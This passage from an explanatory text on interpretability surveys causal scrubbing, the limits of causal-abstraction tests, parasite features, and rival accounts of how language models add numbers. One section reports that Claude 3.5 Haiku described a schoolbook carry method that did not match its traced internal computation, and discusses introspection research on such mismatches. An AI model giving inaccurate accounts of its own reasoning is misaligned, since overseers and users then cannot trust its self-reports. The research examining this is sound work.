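Most researchers permit only linear translations, such as rotations, partly because later layers can easily use information that such translations can extract. But this restriction can rule out real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences and store each symbol's position in the size of a vector, which no linear translation can separate out. In 2025 they knew of no similar case in a large language model.

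### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions mostly test whether changes that should affect the answer do so. Causal scrubbing tests whether changes that should not affect it leave it alone. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety organisation, introduced the method. It reads a hypothesis as permission to make two kinds of replacement:

- An activation that stands for a variable can take its value from any other input on which the variable is the same.
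- An activation that the hypothesis treats as unimportant can take its value from any input at all.

Software works back from the output towards the inputs, making every replacement the hypothesis permits and drawing new random inputs as it goes. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

For the equality network, the hypothesis is the alignment map above. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair is unequal, so the values of h₁ and h₂ can be replaced with those from any other input with an unequal first pair. This may change them from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the answer stays "different". The network's answer on each of the sixteen inputs stays the same under every permitted replacement.

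Suppose someone claims that h₁ alone stands for B₁ and that h₂ is unimportant. A random input sets h₂ to 1 a quarter of the time. When the first pair is equal, setting h₂ to 1 makes the answer wrong, so the network is right only 75% of the time. When the pair is unequal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 in three cases out of eight, so the network is right 62.5% of the time. Its overall accuracy falls from 100% to about 69%.

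Redwood Research reports such results as the share of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers:

recovered = (randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − original loss)

The randomised loss is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. In the example, the error rate, used as the loss, is 50% after shuffling, 31% after scrubbing and 0% originally, so the false hypothesis recovers about 38%.

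Redwood Research used the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. One hypothesis was that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing parentheses, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its opening one. The researchers could start with a broad claim like this and add detail, measuring at each step how much of the transformer's performance remained.

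### False hypotheses that pass

Erik Jenner and colleagues compared these tests on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and found that each accepts hypotheses that others reject. The simplest hypothesis that always passes causal scrubbing has a variable for every part of the network, and each variable stores all its inputs. This hypothesis explains nothing, but it passes because it implies that every detail matters, so it permits no replacements and performance cannot fall.

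Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose which inputs can replace one another, and never intervenes on it. Unlike the swap from "same" to "different", scrubbing therefore doesn't test the predicted effect of changing a variable. It is stricter in another respect, because it can give an activation a different value on each path to the output, which produces combinations that interchange interventions do not.

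Both tests compare only outputs, while the consistency condition covers every variable, so a rule can pass both tests without meeting the condition. In the equality network, the rival rule that counts the 1s does this when the whole first hidden layer is taken to hold the count. Swapping in the layer from a source always gives the source's answer, and so does swapping in the source's count, so interchange accuracy is perfect. Scrubbing also leaves every answer unchanged. But the layer cannot hold the count, because all four units are 0 both on (0, 0, 0, 0), which has no 1s, and on (0, 0, 1, 1), which has two. A test that also compared the count with the hidden layer would reject the rule.

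Averaging the loss makes the test miss more errors. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it gains 10 or loses 20. It can answer "I don't know" in any round for 0 points. A model that cannot unscramble numbers should guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and answer "I don't know" in hard ones.

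Suppose we hypothesize that the model guesses in easy rounds but gets the answer right in hard ones. Scrubbing can then replace a hard input with an easy one on which the model's guess happens to match the correct bit for the hard input. This happens half the time, so the average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. In easy rounds it falls to 0.25. The overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, although the hypothesis is false and scrubbing has changed what the model does.

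A hypothesis can get a perfect recovery score even if the scrubbed network computes a different function from the original. In a comment on the appendix, a reader describes a network that outputs sin(x), tested on data where the target is always 0. If scrubbing turned the output into cos(x), the average squared error over a full cycle would still be ½, so the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss.

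Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones, input by input, as interchange tests do, would catch some false hypotheses, but it would also require a hypothesis to explain the network's random errors. It would still miss parts of the network that cancel out. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a hypothesis that includes only one of the three terms gives the right output for every input.

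### Testing the tests

Testing which measures detect bad explanations requires systems whose correct explanation is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. The systems include a gas of simulated particles explained by a gas law, a computer chip explained by its instructions, and a transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers. For each system, the researchers wrote the alignment map by hand and made deliberately wrong versions of the explanation.

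Of more than thirty measures tested, only those based on causal abstraction reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones. Measures based on comparing outputs, finding information in activations, or comparing sensitivity to inputs did not do so reliably.

The causal measures also differed from one another. In six further experiments, each explanation had a subtle flaw, and interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the flaws. It checks only outputs and does not intervene on the parts of a system that the explanation leaves out.

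Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error, which detected all six flaws. It is the average difference between the algorithm's values and the system's translated values over many random interventions. Some interventions overwrite parts of the system the explanation leaves out, and any effect on the result counts as an error. Without these interventions, the measure missed two of the flaws.

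A part left out of an explanation can still be relevant. The alignment map for the equality network omits the second hidden layer because its units are intermediate steps in the final comparison. Overwriting those units with noise would change the answer and count against the explanation even though it is correct. To avoid this, the test would first have to treat the second layer and the output as a single step.

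With the new measure, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation in most of the systems, though the gas needed more. To see how the number of interventions needed grows, Méloux and colleagues tested a false explanation of the ranking transformer that fails only when the first number in the list is the smallest. This happens less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length. That number therefore depends mainly on how rarely an explanation fails, rather than on the size of the network.

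In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the alignment map. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong algorithm can still pass under their measure if the chosen map is complicated enough.

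## Why the same network can pass for many algorithms

If researchers can choose any alignment map, a perfect score on the tests in the previous section may reflect the map rather than the network. Philosophers encountered the same problem in the 1980s when discussing rocks and walls instead of networks.

### Rocks that run programs

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system runs a program if the system's states can be mapped to the program's so that each step of the program matches a step of the system. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet.

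Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock in the sun warms from 10.1 to 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 degrees. If we label the first and third temperatures "A" and the other two "B", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. We can do the same for any program and any object whose state keeps changing. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar. Philosophers call these triviality arguments, because if every object runs every program, it is trivial to say that a computer or a brain runs one.

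David Chalmers replied in 1996 that labelling a single history is not enough. The state of a computation has several parts, and each must correspond to a separate part of the system. Those parts must also affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. If changing one part of the program's state would change the next step, then changing the matching part of the rock must have the matching effect, and labelling the rock's temperatures does not guarantee this.

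Geiger, Harding and Icard present causal abstraction as a precise version of this requirement. A 2025 theorem, which they call an even stronger triviality argument, shows that the requirement alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, if the alignment map can be any invertible function. The match is perfect under every interchange intervention. The proof makes five assumptions:

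1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable in the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
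5. The network gives the right answers.

They also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The equality network doesn't satisfy it, because its first hidden layer is all zeros on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This is why the test in the previous section could reject the rule that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄.

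But suppose we add four units to that layer that copy the inputs and have no outgoing weights. The network's answers stay the same, but every input now produces different activations in this layer. We can then build a map under which the rejected rule passes:

1. Number the inputs from 0 to 15, so that (0, 0, 0, 0) is 0 and (0, 0, 1, 1) is 3.
2. Choose new coordinates for the layer so that on every real input, each coordinate holds the input's number. Give one coordinate to each of the rule's two variables. The number is enough to look up whether x₁ equals x₃ and whether x₂ equals x₄.
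3. Swap the first coordinate, using input 0 as the base and input 3 as the source. The two coordinates are now 3 and 0, a combination that no input produces. The rule predicts "different", because x₁ and x₃ differ in the source while x₂ and x₄ match in the base.
4. Let the map translate this combination back into unused activations for which the network answers "different", such as h₄ = 1 with every other unit at 0.
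5. Do the same for every other combination.

The rule now passes every test, because the map contains a table of the rule's predictions. The general proof works the same way, one layer at a time. Activations are real numbers, so there are always more unused ones than combinations to translate. The spare unit in each layer preserves the values of earlier variables.

Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting because the map needs perfect information about the network and the interventions. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

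### Aligning untrained networks

To test whether such maps can be learned, they ran distributed alignment search with a more flexible map, replacing the rotation with a reversible network. This is a small neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. Adding layers makes the map more complex.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task. Under rotations, a trained network matched the algorithm that makes two separate comparisons much less closely in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Under a ten-layer reversible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher who used rotations would have concluded that the comparisons are available only in the early layers, while one who used the more flexible map would have found no difference between layers.

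Rotations had failed to match the algorithm that stores the first object, and it stayed near chance (50%) even with the more flexible map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden layers do contain the first object but that the map was too small to use it.

They then applied the method to an untrained network with random weights. The most complex map still reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%.

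The results on language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification. The algorithm used a single inner variable to record whether the first or the second name was repeated, then output the other name. The models came from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm could be aligned with untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. It could also be aligned, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, even though they still could not do the task.

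The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's.

An untrained model can't be carrying out the algorithm, so the complex map must be carrying it out instead. The results for simpler maps are more informative, because they suggest that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to extract, as one would expect if the model had come to use it. Sutter and colleagues find this reading tempting but say they cannot justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the task by itself.

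They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they can find any algorithm in any network. There is no principled rule for how complex a map to allow between these extremes. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

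### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even without any learned map, a network can have many rival explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks so small that a computer could check the candidate explanations one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.

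They looked for explanations in two ways. One was to find circuits and then interpret them. They counted a circuit as perfect if it got every answer right with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 such circuits. For each one, they then listed every way to assign logic gates to its units that was consistent with the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

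The other way was to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. They tried two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both algorithms always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ. In the search, 159 ways of matching the algorithms' variables to groups of units had perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

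Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The search that started from circuits undercounted because it skipped the densest ones. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of units. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after about four gates.

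These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they count the same algorithm in different units as two explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed in their work on copying that different circuits can carry out the same mechanism. But the two XOR algorithms differ in their steps, and both passed the standard test.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simple explanations would settle the matter. In their experiments, choosing the simplest or smallest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also question whether one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

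They see two broad responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The other is to set stricter requirements for an explanation, such as justifying what it leaves out. The Causal Abstraction Error in the previous section, which some of the same researchers developed, takes this second approach.

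### Parasite features

Linear maps can mislead even though they are too simple to contain a table of predictions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly continues "The key" with "is" and "The keys" with "are". In some layer, one direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The paper then adds a neuron to this layer. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

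A linear map can nevertheless make the subject's gender appear to control the verb. Let g be the inert neuron, and let n be the position along the number direction, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". The map replaces g and n with

u = g, v = n − g

This loses no information, since n = u + v. We can then copy u from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, leaving v unchanged.

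| Run | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" (base) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" (source) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| Base with u from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

Copying g in the original coordinates would leave n at −1 and the verb at "is". In the new coordinates, v has to stay at 0, so n rises along with g. The model responds to the change in n, but only the map connects n to gender. (This is a simplified version of the original example, in which the map uses a direction at 45 degrees to both g and n.)

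Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates inputs by some property to a direction that steers the output, although the model does not use that property to set the output. Real models can have parasite features without an extra neuron, because their activations already encode many properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task.

They also prove when a linear map of this kind exists. A swap moves the activations along the steering direction by

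shift = m × (source − base, measured along the separating direction)

where the map determines the multiplier m. In the example, the separating direction is g, its value changes by 2, and m is 1, so n rises by 2. For the false feature to pass, m must be large enough for every swap between a masculine and a feminine subject to reach the intended side of the boundary between "is" and "are". It must also be small enough that a swap between two subjects of the same gender never crosses the boundary. A suitable m exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. The proof does not require any causal link between the two directions. A similar result holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

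### Agreement and addition

They tested the idea on Pythia-1B with the rule "use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one", which no competent model of English follows. They compared ordinary rotations with a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. On sentences held out from training, the more flexible map gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb's number in many layers, while rotations had a weaker effect.

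Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, so the false match is harmless. The second experiment concerned a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, the ones digits sum to 11, so they carry a 1 to the tens column. Researchers had suggested in an interpretability benchmark that language models might store this carry as a separate variable, but searches using rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right.

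If the carry is a separate variable, copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The more flexible map produced such changes with high accuracy, which would normally be strong evidence that the model stores the carry.

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same swap change the answer by some other amount. For every amount from 1 to 9, the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, even though a carry that adds 7, for example, makes no sense in decimal arithmetic. The method would therefore have seemed to confirm any of these algorithms.

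Removing the two coordinates from the model's activations also gave evidence against the carry explanation. Accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, close to the average of 99.1% after removing two random coordinates. Although the two coordinates were enough to control the answer, the model could add almost as well without them. This evidence is not conclusive, because self-repair could hide some of the damage.

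They also moved activations to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both false cases, the inputs separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other. They repeated this for subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the subject's number. There, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones.

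None of this proves that Llama has no carry variable. The model might store one in a non-linear form that these maps cannot isolate.

### The subspace illusion and its critics

Parasite features resemble an illusion that Makelov and colleagues described earlier. The illusion also combines two directions, but both are unusual. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, because later layers don't use it. The other can steer the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. Patching along a direction between the two uses the difference in the first direction to activate the dormant one. The output changes as predicted, but through a pathway the model does not normally use.

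Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be faithful even if it involves directions that don't affect later layers. For example, suppose two neurons each hold a sum S, but the next layer reads only one of them. The direction in which both neurons rise together is still a good description of where the network stores S, even though one of the neurons has no effect on the next layer. They also argued that an explanation found by distributed alignment search remains useful if it lets people predict and manipulate the model.

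Sutter and colleagues treat the subspace illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. The steering direction in a parasite feature can be one that the model uses all the time, such as the direction for verb number, and the separating direction can matter elsewhere, as gender does when the model chooses between "he" and "she". A researcher who checked only for ignored or dormant directions could therefore miss a parasite feature.

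The defence based on ignored directions doesn't cover these cases, because the objection is that the map joins two unrelated properties. The defence based on usefulness is harder to dismiss, because a parasite feature does let someone control the verb. But anyone who concludes that the model chooses verbs by gender will make wrong predictions about ordinary sentences.

### Constraining the map

The usual restriction to linear maps excludes lookup tables like the one that made the rejected rule pass, but the addition experiment shows that it doesn't exclude parasites. It also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues (2025) recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the variables in question are stored this way. That reason has to come from elsewhere, because a test that assumes linearity can't establish it.

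Another option is to prefer simple maps, even if they are nonlinear. The Pythia experiments offer some support for this, because simple maps worked only after training, while complex ones also worked before it. But in the addition experiment, a map barely more complex than a rotation produced a false match.

Testing on new inputs is a good check against memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Parasite features can pass this check because the directions they join also apply to new words. In another of the 2026 experiments, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control the judgement. With nouns and adjectives not used to train the map, swapping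 the topic still made the intended judgement 37 times as likely relative to the other one, on average.

A more revealing test is to fit the same kind of map to a hypothesis that is certainly false, such as that an untrained network runs the algorithm or that a carry adds 7. If the map fits the false hypothesis as well as the serious one, its fit to the serious one is not evidence. This control takes little extra work, and it exposed the problem in both papers.

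Researchers can also check whether the two directions are independent. One kind of evidence is that they concern unrelated properties, such as gender and verb number. Another is an experiment showing that moving along the separating direction does not shift the boundary that the steering direction sets. Sutter and colleagues think that either is generally sufficient, but that neither is necessary. They do not define "causally independent" exactly, so these checks require judgement. Independence is easy to judge for gender and verb number, but harder for a carry, because a carry affects the tens digit.

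Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, instead ask which changes of coordinates are always safe. They assume that each variable in the algorithm already has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every algorithm built on those blocks only if it rearranges values within each block and then, at most, moves coordinates to new positions. A change that mixes blocks may preserve a particular algorithm, but it always breaks at least one other.

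Their example has two bits, x₁ and x₂, each holding one variable. The new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. In these coordinates, setting x₁ to 0 means setting y₁ to the value of y₂, so a simple intervention on one variable becomes an operation that depends on another.

The false link between gender and verbs also comes from mixing, since v = n − g combines two directions the model keeps separate. If g and n were separate blocks, a map that did not mix blocks could not create the link. But researchers would have to know the right blocks in advance, and finding them is much of an alignment map's purpose.

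### Whether a contrived match counts

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not think the theorem refutes their account of implementation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, however contrived the map, because they think people should be able to use a causal explanation to control a system and work out what would happen if things were different. A contrived map makes this possible for every intervention the algorithm covers, and it lets people change one variable without changing the others. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for building such controls.

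Other philosophers would restrict the maps instead, some by allowing only natural groupings of physical states and others by requiring that the states already represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that such restrictions need a justification beyond predicting and controlling the system as it stands.

They do hold that many such implementations are poor explanations. The previous section described a circuit with the inner variables D₁ and D₂, which never compares x₃ with x₄ separately. On their account, it implements the rule with three comparisons, and the intuition that it doesn't is about what makes a good explanation. A contrived map would be hard to improve on if someone wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one time. But researchers usually also want to know what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried. The map that rescued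 the rejected rule doesn't help with that, because its table covers only sixteen inputs.

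## How language models add: three explanations compared

In the previous section, alignment maps seemed to find a stored carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but they just as easily found a nonsensical carry that adds 7, so the test did not establish how the model adds. Researchers have published three explanations of how language models add two numbers in a single step, completing a prompt such as "36+59=" without writing any working. One comes from tracing features, one from the geometry of the activations, and one from cataloguing neurons. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on the subject into work that finds an algorithm and work that finds pattern matching.

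### A rough size and an exact last digit

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To label the features, they recorded how active each one was at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When this activity is plotted on a grid, a feature for one sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

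The graph contains parallel paths. In one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92". In another, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". A further path estimates the size more precisely. A rough size and an exact last digit are enough to determine the sum, because 95 is the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

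No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, just as none could detect an unequal pair in the equality network. The model therefore needs the lookup step, which uses a memorised addition table for single digits.

In Ameisen and colleagues' tests of the graph, suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the size path and left the last-digit path alone. The final 8 in 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, but by the same reasoning suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and it gave 91. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for why the model gave these particular answers.

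The same lookup features are active outside arithmetic problems. When a citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9 changes the prediction to 1998.

### The method the model describes

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the question had not made it switch to that method. The description is roughly right about the last digit but wrong about the tens, which come from the estimate of the sum's size.

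They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it learns to do arithmetic through weight adjustments that no text describes.

The answers of 98 and 91 don't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1, as would any last digits that add up to 11. A sharper test would replace the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 6 and 0, which don't produce a carry. The schoolbook method would then give 86, while separate paths should give 96, because the size would stay near 92.

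*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions for a model's report about itself to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes in a way that does not go through the model's own written output. Claude's explanation is inaccurate, so it fails the first condition. It may also fail the second, since anyone who saw the problem and the answer could have written it.

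*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether the decision and the report share computation, a criterion that does not require reading the report. For addition, one could test whether suppressing the size path changes the explanation as well as the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tries to correct mismatches between explanation and computation by training models to describe their internal workings.

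A model that writes out its addition column by column differs from one that doesn't, because later steps can use the carries written in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies this with four-digit sums in which the researchers can change the incoming carry while keeping the rest of the arithmetic the same.

### Numbers on a helix

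Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly add 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of pairs from 0 to 99. They modelled the residual stream at the token for a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry places the number on a line, and each cosine and sine place it on a circle. Moving around a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

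On this account, the models add by the clock procedure that researchers had found in small networks, rotating by one number's angle and then the other's. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

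The circles cannot distinguish 95 from 195, but the line can.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, using the fitted helix in place of the real activation. In GPT-J, patching in the real activation raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The helix, which uses only nine numbers, raised it by 7.21. The nine directions that capture most of the variation in the activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it can fit any data.

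They then followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using the trigonometric identities of the clock procedure, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b explained less in Llama, which may use other methods as well.

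They chose three of the four periods because a Fourier transform of the activations had spikes there. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that such spikes are weak evidence on their own. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger spike at 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear probe could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. The case for the helix therefore depends on the patching results.

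### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and concluded that models use neither an algorithm nor memorised answers. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models on the four basic arithmetic operations.

They first used activation patching to find a circuit, which consisted of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads. When they replaced every other component with its average, the circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness, where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every component averaged. The score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a high score does not guarantee that the right answer has the highest logit.

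In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and late layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers and looked for patterns. One neuron, for example, activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the remainder after division, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. Software assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that most activated the neuron overlapped enough with the prompts the heuristic covers. This classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

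Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers from about 95% by an average of 29 points. The effect on other prompts was smaller. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for equations, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. But a simple probe can already read the answer in the layers that contain these neurons, so the copied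 activations may have supplied the answer itself rather than a way to calculate it.

### One computation at different grains

The clock and the heuristics are more compatible than they seem. Suppose a neuron reads the circle with period 10 and receives the input

cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9

where s is the sum. The cosine is 1 if the sum ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for every other digit. After a ReLU, the neuron is active only for sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic about remainders, Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as part of the clock, and an attribution graph might contain a matching feature labelled "the sum ends in 5".

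In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fit both descriptions. The researchers began with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and might have moved six places around it instead. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

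Sometimes the model answered 114, which fits the helix because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. For questions about months that the model got wrong, the same procedure still recovered the correct intermediate sum 63% of the time.

Most of layer 18's contribution to these sums comes from 28 neurons. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off the layer's other MLP neurons lowered it only to 86%, with the drop mostly on problems with two large numbers. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow of varying length to the circle for its period, and the arrows in a group combine to point at the sum. Switching off the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability to neighbouring numbers, as expected if they help distinguish odd from even.

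This explains part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not. The clock's trigonometric identities require multiplication, and each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one signal depended on the starting month, day or hour and the other on how far to move. But for ordinary addition, both signals in every neuron depended on both numbers, so the calculation is harder to separate into steps.

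Some differences between the explanations remain. Ameisen and colleagues found features for sums that begin with a particular digit, such as 9, and these features do not correspond to circles. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research by Baeumel and colleagues in which models used separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was a single token. A model may also use several methods at once. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about a related task and adds that even interventions do not uniquely identify the model's algorithm.

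Evidence from Llama suggests that the clock and many of the heuristics describe the same neurons. The clock explanation includes the further claim that one operation, rotation, covers every pair of numbers. Nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

### Which mistakes each explanation predicts

Both the attribution graph and the helix lead us to expect that wrong answers will tend to be off by 10. In the graph, if the estimate of size is too far off but the last digit is right, the model answers 85 or 105 instead of 95 for 36 + 59. On the helix, 85 and 105 have the same position as 95 on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, and are only 36° away from it on the circle for 100.

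When GPT-J gave a wrong number, its answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too low, but only if the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such problems were not significantly more common among these errors. They think the errors arise when the model converts the helix to logits, which rise and fall with a period of 10. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why more answers are too low than too high.

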